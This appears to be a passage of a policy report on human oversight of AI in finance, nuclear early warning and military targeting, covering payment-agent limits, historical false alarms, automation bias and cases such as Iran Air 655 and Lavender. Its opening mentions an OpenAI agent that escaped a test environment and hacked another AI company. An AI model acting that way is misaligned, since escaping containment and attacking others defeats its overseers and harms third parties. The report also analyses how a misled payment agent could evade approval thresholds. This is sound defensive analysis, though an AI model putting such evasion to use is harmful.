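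The FSB published the final version on 15 October, after a summer in which an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company. It strengthened its advice on agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, and the guidance calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The draft had suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees". After the GFMA and JPMorgan Chase objected, the FSB dropped the phrase and warned that agents do not reason like humans.

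The guidance remains voluntary, but Freas and colleagues expect it to influence how supervisors work, and a bank that ignores it may have to explain why. The IIF worries about this and asked the FSB to present its case studies only as illustrations.

| Rule or guidance | Main control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Brokers' limits on orders before they reach an exchange | Binding |
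| US circuit breakers | Automatic halts after large price moves | Binding |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Testing, monitoring and a kill switch at each firm | Binding |
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Testing of banks' models, excluding generative and agentic AI | Guidance |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Firms' technology risks and supervision of critical suppliers | Binding, though recommendations to suppliers are not |
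| UK critical third parties regime | Direct supervision of suppliers | Binding once the Treasury designates a company |
| EU AI Act | Credit scoring, life and health insurance, general-purpose models | Binding, with the high-risk duties due later |
| FSB sound practices, October 2026 | Governance of AI, including approval triggers for agents | Voluntary |

### An agent that pays the bills

The design of a limit matters as much as its existence. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and a manager must approve any payment above £10,000. A criminal sends the agent 100 false invoices for £9,900 each, and the agent pays one every two seconds. In a little over three minutes, the agent has paid out £990,000 without asking the manager to approve anything. A fault that made the agent pay one genuine £9,900 bill 100 times would have the same result.

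A cumulative limit applies to the total of the payments. Suppose the agent can pay out no more than £50,000 a day without approval. The first five payments come to £49,500. The sixth would bring the total to £59,400, so the payment system holds it and the rest until the manager has reviewed them. But the agent is still running and will have a new allowance the next day.

A stop control halts the agent itself. Suppose the payment system cuts off the agent's access when it orders a fourth payment within a minute. Only the first three payments, worth £29,700 in total, go through. The agent cannot start again until someone has found out what happened.

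| Controls in place | Payments that go through on the first day | Loss on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 threshold | 100 | £990,000 |
| Threshold and £50,000 daily limit | 5 | £49,500 |
| Threshold, daily limit and stop control | 3 | £29,700 |

A criminal could still get round all three by sending five invoices a day, hours apart. After 20 working days the loss would again be £990,000. A monthly limit of £200,000 would catch this on the fifth day, after £198,000 had been lost. Firms therefore need limits over more than one period, and someone to occasionally check payments that broke no limit.

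The limits also have to cover the company's whole account. If the agent could create ten helpers, each with its own £50,000 allowance, the company could lose £495,000 a day. Ramasamy wants helpers to inherit the original agent's limits, but this works only if they all share one allowance. The payment system should enforce the limits, because an attacker who can mislead the agent may also get it to ignore its instructions.

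Every limit will sometimes stop a legitimate payment. A company that normally pays £80,000 a day would need a higher daily limit. Otherwise, its manager would have to approve routine bills and might stop reading them. The industry is right that one figure for every firm would work badly. Regulators could still require each firm to have a threshold, a cumulative limit and a stop control, but let the firm choose the amounts, as the market access rule does for brokers.

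### Stopping a whole market

Prices can collapse even when every firm's agents stay within their limits. Breeden's market-wide switch is meant for this situation, but it would be hard to design.

To switch off a faulty AI, an exchange would first have to know which orders came from it. European exchanges can identify algorithmic orders, and the algorithms behind them, from labels that trading firms attach, but the labels do not show whether several firms' algorithms depend on the same supplier's model. Switching off every automated trader would be simpler, but it would remove many of the buyers. Circuit breakers already avoid both problems by halting all trading. A separate switch for AI would add most to these when one identifiable model was malfunctioning and the rest of the market was working normally.

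The Bank of England has not proposed a rule. In April 2026 it rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was testing AI risks with scenarios and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is also studying, with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and an international research hub, which design features of AI agents lead to herding, in which many traders make the same trade at once. Breeden suggests this work could also examine whether developers should build public policy goals into the agents.

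Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a wider range of dangers in a speech on 16 November 2026. According to CNA, he said that trading models could herd into the same trades and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. He also warned that banks may be unable to tell whether a customer has authorised an AI agent that tries to use an account. The speech had no legal force. It followed a Federal Reserve report in which 87% of the people surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, though many were thinking of cyberattacks or a fall in AI companies' earnings. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had raised a similar concern in April, noting that AI companies were borrowing more to pay for their investments. Its next assessment was due on 7 July.

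One of Barr's warnings is that customers' AI agents could cause a bank run even when they work properly. If the agents all read the same bad news about a bank, they could move deposits elsewhere within seconds. Each payment would be authorised and sensible for that customer, so a control that looks for faulty agents would not stop it. The bank could slow all withdrawals, but that might convince customers that the news was true. Deposit insurance would calm customers whose savings it fully covers, but others might still withdraw, and the central bank might have far less time than in past runs to decide whether to lend to the bank.

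## Whether AI can make nuclear warning more reliable

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning expect it to reduce false alarms, while critics expect it to cause new ones that are harder to recognise. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) sees some truth in both views. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. But Agahi doubts that AI can understand the political and military context that makes a launch a threat.

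Pavel Podvig worries more about the people who would read the output. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he describes officers who spent half an hour dealing with random numbers on a screen. He asks readers to imagine that the officers had instead seen a polished assessment from a sophisticated algorithm. Calling headquarters might not have helped if nobody there knew how the algorithm had reached its conclusion.

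### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the warning to data from test software that reached the live display in a way nobody could explain. It calls press reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

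Sensor data revealed the mistake, as Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained in a memo to President Carter attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. They noticed anomalies in less than a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and detected nothing. Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes after the data appeared. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard.

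The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer and was caused by a much smaller fault, in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At about 2.25 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, bomber crews had orders to board their aircraft and start the engines. Brown's second memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), reports that Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles after six minutes, the Pentagon's showed 200 from submarines after twelve, and the next display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

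Officers realised within minutes that the data was wrong, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were shown different attacks. Yet the formal conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off in the meantime. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the delay. He suspects that a checklist option for displays the officers did not trust would have helped.

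NORAD tried to reproduce the fault and installed a program to catch any repeat. The fault returned on 6 June, but the new program did not immediately identify it, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time the conference ended about four minutes after the first display, although Strategic Air Command kept its own alert going for 17 minutes.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from misleading sensor data. The Soviet Union had added satellites to its warning system that year, hoping to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to 30. Shortly after midnight, a bunker south of Moscow received a report that the United States had launched a missile, and then reports of four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors. The satellite's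 designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep such light out, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, decided that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. Forden and colleagues do not say how long he took to decide. Ground radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack at first, because they would detect missiles only about 15 minutes before impact. The Soviet Union also planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, so a wrong decision by Petrov would probably not have caused a launch by itself. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite that watched the same bases from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

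On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Computers classed it as a combat missile, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the missile forces' command centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, a duty general sent the alert to the highest level, and it activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

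The error lasted a few minutes, until the military identified the rocket as harmless. People disagree about how close this came to disaster, partly because Russia had still not officially disclosed the details ten years later, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. But Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites several sources who said that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. When Norway launched a similar rocket in 1999, Russian sensors correctly showed that it posed no threat.

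Software that recognised missiles better would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the satellites and radars had correctly detected nothing. It might have helped in 1983, but only if its developers had already collected examples of the sunlight reflections that caused the alarm, and they had had little time to do so because the satellites were new. In 1995 the Russians mainly needed to match a radar track to a letter from Norway announcing the rocket launch, which an ordinary database could have done.

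AI may have more to offer in routine work. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 first-level conferences at the American command posts between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers called 147 of these over possible threats to North America, and the rest were routine. Only four alarms reached the next level, and none reached the level that includes the president. Simulated attack data in the live system caused one of the four, and the faulty chip caused another. The other two came from a falling rocket body and a Soviet missile exercise, and better software might have recognised either one sooner.

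### How likely is an alarm to be real?

A sensor can be extremely accurate and still give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how this happens. Let *p* be the chance of an attack in any ten-minute window before an alarm sounds, known as the prior. Let *d* be the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and *f* the chance that it gives a false alarm when there is none. Then:

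chance that an alarm is real = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a hypothetical sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one window in a million, and the prior probability of an attack in any one window is 1 in 10 million. Ten million windows last about 190 years. In that time the sensor would, on average, detect about one attack and give ten false alarms, or one false alarm roughly every 19 years. An alarm would therefore have about a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of being real.

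In a crisis the prior might rise to 1 in 10,000 per window, or about 1.4% per day. An alarm from the same sensor would then be real about 99% of the time.

A second sensor can have a similar effect even in calm periods. Suppose it works independently, also detects 99.9% of attacks, and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 windows. It would repeat only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms, so if both gave an alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise from 9% to 99%. But if a common cause, such as a shared computer fault, made the second sensor repeat half of the first one's false alarms, the chance would be only 17%.

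| Illustrative case | Attacks detected in 10 million windows | False alarms in 10 million windows | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, calm period | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| One sensor, crisis | 999 | 10 | 99% |
| Two independent sensors, calm period | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two sensors, half of false alarms shared, calm period | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| One improved sensor with a tenth of the false alarms, calm period | 1 | 1 | 50% |

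The last row shows what AI might achieve by making a single sensor ten times less prone to false alarms. This would help, but less than adding an independent second sensor. If the improvement also made the two sensors share half of their remaining false alarms, an alarm from both would be real 67% of the time, compared with 99% for an ordinary sensor with an independent partner. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge an AI warning system, because it might also make existing checks less independent.

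The crisis figure depends on the prior being correct. If officers believe the chance of attack has risen to 1 in 10,000 when it is still 1 in 10 million, they will be 99% sure of an alarm that is probably false. Low tension between the superpowers made officials sceptical of the 1979 alarm from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The National Security Archive summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same alarm could have led to bomber launches or worse if tensions had been serious.

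Petrov's reasoning also fits the formula. He considered how likely a real attack was to look like the one on his screen. Suppose only 1% of real attacks would begin with five missiles, but a false alarm of this kind would always show about five. In the illustrative crisis, the chance that the alarm was real would fall from 99% to 50%. But an enemy might choose a small attack, and Petrov had no record of past attacks from which to estimate how often that would happen, nor would an AI system.

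### What testing cannot establish

A perfect test record can only put an upper limit on a system's likely failure rate. If a system has a chance *q* of failing each test, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once *q* is more than about 3/*n*. So if a system passes all 1,000 tests in a trial, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

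Showing with this confidence that a sensor gives fewer than one false alarm per million windows would take 57 years, or 3 million windows, without a false alarm. Showing that it misses fewer than one attack in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attacks. Saltini and Pan suggest a ceiling of 1 in 10 million per year for the risk of accidental launch, which would take 30 million years to test directly. They would calculate the risk instead, but they acknowledge that such methods don't handle human and organisational errors well. Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails also underestimates the risk if one fault can disable several safeguards and the calculation omits that fault.

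The same rule shows that the historical record is weak evidence about the prior. No state has launched a nuclear missile attack in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. If the yearly risk had been constant, this record would show only that it was probably below 4%. Risks of 4% and one in a million would both fit. With the illustrative single sensor, an alarm would be real more than 40% of the time if the risk were 4%, and almost certainly false if it were one in a million. The risk has not been constant either, so the average for those years is a poor guide to the risk on a particular night.

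All these limits assume that the tests represent the conditions in which the system will be used. For a nuclear attack, developers have to rely heavily on simulations, and a model may learn features of the simulation that a real attack would lack. If every simulated missile follows a clean track, the model might miss one behind heavy jamming. The 1979 alarm suggests that a model could also mistake false data for an attack. The data came from a simulated attack, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was not real. A model trained on similar scenarios might have classified it as an attack with great confidence.

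Deliberate deception would make past performance an even poorer guide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that corrupted training data and misleading inputs could go unnoticed in a large, opaque model. A false alarm rate measured on ordinary clouds and satellites does not apply to an opponent who searches for the few inputs that fool the system. A nuclear rival would usually have more reason to hide an attack than to fake one, since a fake could provoke a real war, but a third party might have more reason to fake one.

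Long before modern AI, Hart and Goldwater raised the related concern of whether the officers who handled the false data so well in June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack just after it. An enemy could deliberately cause false alarms until officers stopped believing the warnings.

A high average score can also hide unreliable performance. Warning software has to handle many slightly different versions of the same scene, such as sunlight on clouds. If a model judges 98% of scenes correctly and its errors fall at random, it would correctly judge all of ten versions of one scene only about 82% of the time.

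A 2% error rate would also be a problem with as many events as there were in 1979, when American command posts held 1,622 first-level conferences. Software that judged each event once would have been wrong about 32 times.

Developers could correct some errors that vary between runs by running a model several times and taking the most common answer. This would not correct a mistake that the model makes every time, so agreement among ten runs of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sensors.

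### AI that looks for faults

AI could also look for faults in the warning system itself. Agahi points out that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and suggests that software could recognise the unusual readings of a failing sensor. In June 1980, NORAD sent false reports of missiles to other command posts. Its own screen received data by a separate route and never showed the missiles, and NORAD had no way at the time to see what it was sending. A program that compared the outgoing messages with the sensor data would have found the contradiction almost at once.

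Such a program would not need machine learning, and neither did NORAD's repairs. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the line checks so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. It also opened a separate test centre, for $16 million, to stop test data from reaching the live system again, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. But GAO (1985) found that NORAD's main command centre still lacked an uninterruptible power supply more than five years after the 1980 alarms.

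AI would be most useful for faults that no simple rule describes, such as a sensor that slowly becomes less accurate or a pattern that appears only across hundreds of sensors. But the AI itself would need thorough testing, since the program NORAD installed to catch a repeat of the June 1980 fault did not catch it in time.

The benefit also depends on whether officers can still see the sensor data directly. If AI merges satellite and radar data into one assessment and officers see nothing else, they no longer have two independent sources, and a single software error can corrupt both. If officers keep the direct feeds and the AI gives a separate opinion, they can still compare the sensors when the AI fails. The American system of 1980 provided only part of this protection. The command posts received data directly from the satellites and from the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles,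 but data from the radars watching for intercontinental missiles came only through NORAD.

After the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. A fault-finding program could support that comparison without being able to start an alert. It could still do harm by wrongly labeling a real attack as a fault. That danger is smaller for a state whose forces can survive a first strike, because its leaders can wait for more evidence.

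### Evidence that would settle the question

Governments could answer part of the question by running the AI beside the existing system on live sensor data, without sending its output to the command posts. If events were still as frequent as in 1979, a two-year trial would cover more than 3,000 of them. If the AI misjudged none, officials could be 95% confident that its error rate on everyday events was below about 1 in 1,000.

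Officials would also need to know how often the AI repeats the existing system's false alarms. Showing that it repeats fewer than 1% would take about 300 false alarms with no repeats. The command posts called 78 conferences about possible threats in 1979, so even if all of them were false alarms, a trial at that rate would take about four years. The result would be valuable because, in the illustrative calm period, confirmation from a second source that repeated 1% of the first sensor's false alarms would still raise the probability that an attack was real from 9% to 91%.

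Unusual and hostile conditions need separate tests. The Federation of American Scientists recommends simulated attacks on both the AI and its operators, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Developers could also leave one natural phenomenon, such as sunlight reflected near the equinox, out of the training data, then check whether the model classifies it as a missile or flags it as uncertain. Repeating each test with small changes would measure consistency, which a single score does not show.

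If an AI system gave fewer false alarms than the existing system, rarely made the same errors and recognised unfamiliar inputs, a ban on AI in warning would be hard to justify on reliability grounds. If it handled everyday events well but failed the hostile tests, the evidence would support using it for maintenance and routine sorting, but not for judging whether an attack was under way. Neither result would show how often it would miss a real attack.

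Officials would also need a baseline for the danger they are trying to reduce. RAND found that the United States does not appear to consistently use any one method to assess the risk of accidental nuclear war. The public has counts of false alarms for 1979 and 1980 because Hart and Goldwater published an unclassified version of their investigation. If the Pentagon released the same counts each year and recorded when it added AI to the warning system, outsiders could at least see whether false alarms had become rarer.

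## Whether human approval catches machine errors

Conditional use rests on the assumption that a person who must approve a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. People noticed the errors in the nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but they could check the faulty display against something else. American officers had sensor data, and Petrov had his own idea of how a real attack would begin. An officer who approves targets from an AI system may have neither.

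### How approval can fail

Suppose software confuses two men with similar names and nominates the wrong one as a target. The analyst reviewing the nomination sees a score, a photograph and a short summary, all from the same software. The summary describes the wrong man consistently, so nothing on the screen looks odd, and studying it for longer would not help much. To catch the error, the analyst would have to open the original intelligence or ask someone who knew the case, and may not have time to do either.

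The analyst often cannot check the software's reasoning either, and can only judge whether its answer looks plausible. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that wrong answers often look plausible.

Incentives may push the analyst towards agreeing with the software. An analyst who overrules a correct nomination has to defend a personal judgement, while one who approves a wrong nomination can blame the software. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, which would favour refusing a strike. But a unit whose superiors keep demanding more targets may feel pressure to approve.

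Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An approval step guards only against bad advice. If software fails to flag that a building is a school, the reviewer has no warning to approve or reject. People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

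Reviewers can become less likely to catch a machine's errors as the machine gets more accurate, because someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

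### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined radar tracking, displays and weapons control. It tracked the airliner accurately, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Aegis recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor, and at nearly 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship. But the crew had told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

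The first error was misidentifying the aircraft. An operator used equipment that requests a code from an aircraft's transponder. It picked up replies from only one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft. He left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds and received a code, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis never attached this code to the airliner's track, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

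Another crew member then reported several times that the aircraft was losing height, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists thought that stress and expectation had led him to distort the data to fit an attack he already believed was happening, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The senior air-defence officer, who sat beside the captain, had the correct altitude on his console. He passed on the reports without checking it, because he had "no reason to doubt them".

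The captain had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his two guns jammed. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship.

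Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. Both thought the captain had acted reasonably given what his crew told him.

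The crew overrode good data, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. Kahn and colleagues go further and say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry contradicts them. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

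The accident is strong evidence that people under stress can add their own errors, but weaker evidence that a more automated ship would not have shot down the airliner. A correct altitude reading and a civilian code do not prove that an aircraft is harmless, and a program that treated any approaching aircraft near a gunfight as hostile if it didn't answer radio calls would have fired too.

### The Patriot shootings

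During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the mistakes began with the Patriot, a ground-based American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado as it returned to base, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq had. The Tornado also failed to identify itself as friendly because its transponder was faulty.

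The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They followed the rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

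Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that a person could check the target before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this check failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit an American F-18 and killed its pilot.

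A person was in the loop in both the Tornado and F-18 cases. The Tornado's crew might have lived if that person had doubted the machine. In the F-18 case, the officer did not realise his order would approve a launch. An army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. After the Vincennes shooting, Crist censured the air-defence officer for failing to check the altitude, but the defence secretary withdrew the censure.

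The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so even a tiny rate of misclassification could kill someone. The board blamed operating rules, displays and software that were poorly suited to these conditions, and called for more operator control.

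These accidents do not show that people would have done better without automation. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot. After the F-18 shooting, the US Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific permission. There were no more accidents, but Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission.

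### Experiments on trusting AI

Experiments can show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, which accident records cannot, because investigators mostly study the mistakes that people missed. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed friends or enemies.

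Participants learned three features to look for, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then judged ten more under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been through extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. This made eight combinations, plus a control condition without advice.

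Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Describing an AI as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, and harder pictures raised it by three to four. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while a lot makes them more careful. The pattern is plausible, but they did not experimentally vary people's knowledge, and the estimate for the top is uncertain because few participants scored that high. Only 25 people answered both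 factual questions about AI correctly.

Switching is also only a rough measure of automation bias, because it includes people who correct a mistake after good advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25.

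| Result | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier trials with AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switching with a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switching with an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Horowitz and Kahn assumed in 2023 that military staff would do this task much as the public did. The West Point cadets' results suggest otherwise. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad AI advice, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested. These differences may be due to the cadets' training, the kind of person who gets into West Point, or the three years between the surveys.

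Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this is probably weak evidence of distrust. If the AI was right about half the time, that figure would be nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations, which presumably includes many cases where cadets had already given the right answer.

The experiment was easier than a real review because participants made their own judgement before they saw the AI's and, in the easier trials, the picture gave them all the evidence they needed to check it. A targeting analyst usually sees the machine's answer first and may never see the raw evidence. The adviser in the experiment was only a description on a screen, and it was wrong far more often than any system an army would field. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They list mid-career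 officers and non-commissioned officers among the groups that researchers still need to study.

### Lavender: allegations and denials

The most serious allegations about cursory approval concern an Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts, the officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched the characteristics of a militant. The resulting list of possible targets held as many as 37,000 people at one point.

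The officers said the army knew Lavender was only 90% accurate. That figure came from random checks by an intelligence unit, according to Ynetnews. In a passage that Longreads (2024) excerpted, one officer described giving each target about "20 seconds", mainly to confirm that it was a man. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone.

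The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and that its analysts must independently examine each target (The Washington Times, 2024). It told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives. CNN's Tara John noted that the army did not dispute that the tool exists. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, reports that the army describes Lavender as simply a database.

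The dispute is partly about words. If a program ranks people by their similarity to known militants, the army could call it a database while its critics call it an AI that identifies suspects. The more important disagreement is about what analysts did with the rankings. An order to examine each target independently and the accounts of six anonymous officers are not enough to establish how widely analysts across the army complied.

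Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the main errors came from a policy that reviewers could not change. But they make this claim in a footnote, based on one later Washington Post article. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

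The established facts are that Lavender exists and that the army uses software to help analysts identify targets. The claims about Lavender's error rate, its role in any particular death and the length of the reviews remain allegations. If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Checking that the target was male would have missed nearly all the men listed by mistake, however long the check took.

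### The 2026 campaign in Iran

Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days during the American campaign in Iran. They consider such tools a key reason that American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time, but they report nothing about errors.

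The most prominent possible case of human approval missing a machine error is the strike on the Iranian girls' school. Gillibrand's question about whether AI helped select the target still has no public answer. The use of AI in a campaign does not show that it caused a particular mistake, and people working from an old map could have made the same error without it. Investigators would need to know how the building came to be on a target list, whether software had labelled it, how old the intelligence was, and what the person who approved the strike could see.

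The number of people checking may still matter. Before 2026, an American army corps using Maven needed only about 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting unit that had more than 2,000. If the output is the same, each person is responsible for about 100 times as many decisions.

### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets with 95% precision, so 50 are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target and catches 40% of the errors will need a little over five and a half hours and will miss 30 wrong targets.

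| Arrangement | Wrong targets approved | Total reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | None |
| One reviewer, 20 seconds each, catches 40% | 30 | 5.6 hours |
| Two reviewers who see the same screen and miss the same errors | 30 | 11.1 hours |
| Two reviewers with independent evidence, each catching 40% | 18 | 11.1 hours |
| One reviewer, five minutes each, catches 80% | 10 | 83 hours |

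Nobody could tell from the approval rate alone whether the reviewers were doing well. A reviewer who caught every error and rejected nothing else would approve 95% of the nominations. One who caught 40% of the errors would approve 98%, and one who caught none would approve them all. JPMorgan Chase's idea of looking for rubber-stamping in approval patterns would therefore detect only large differences in how well reviewers did, unless someone also checked the answers.

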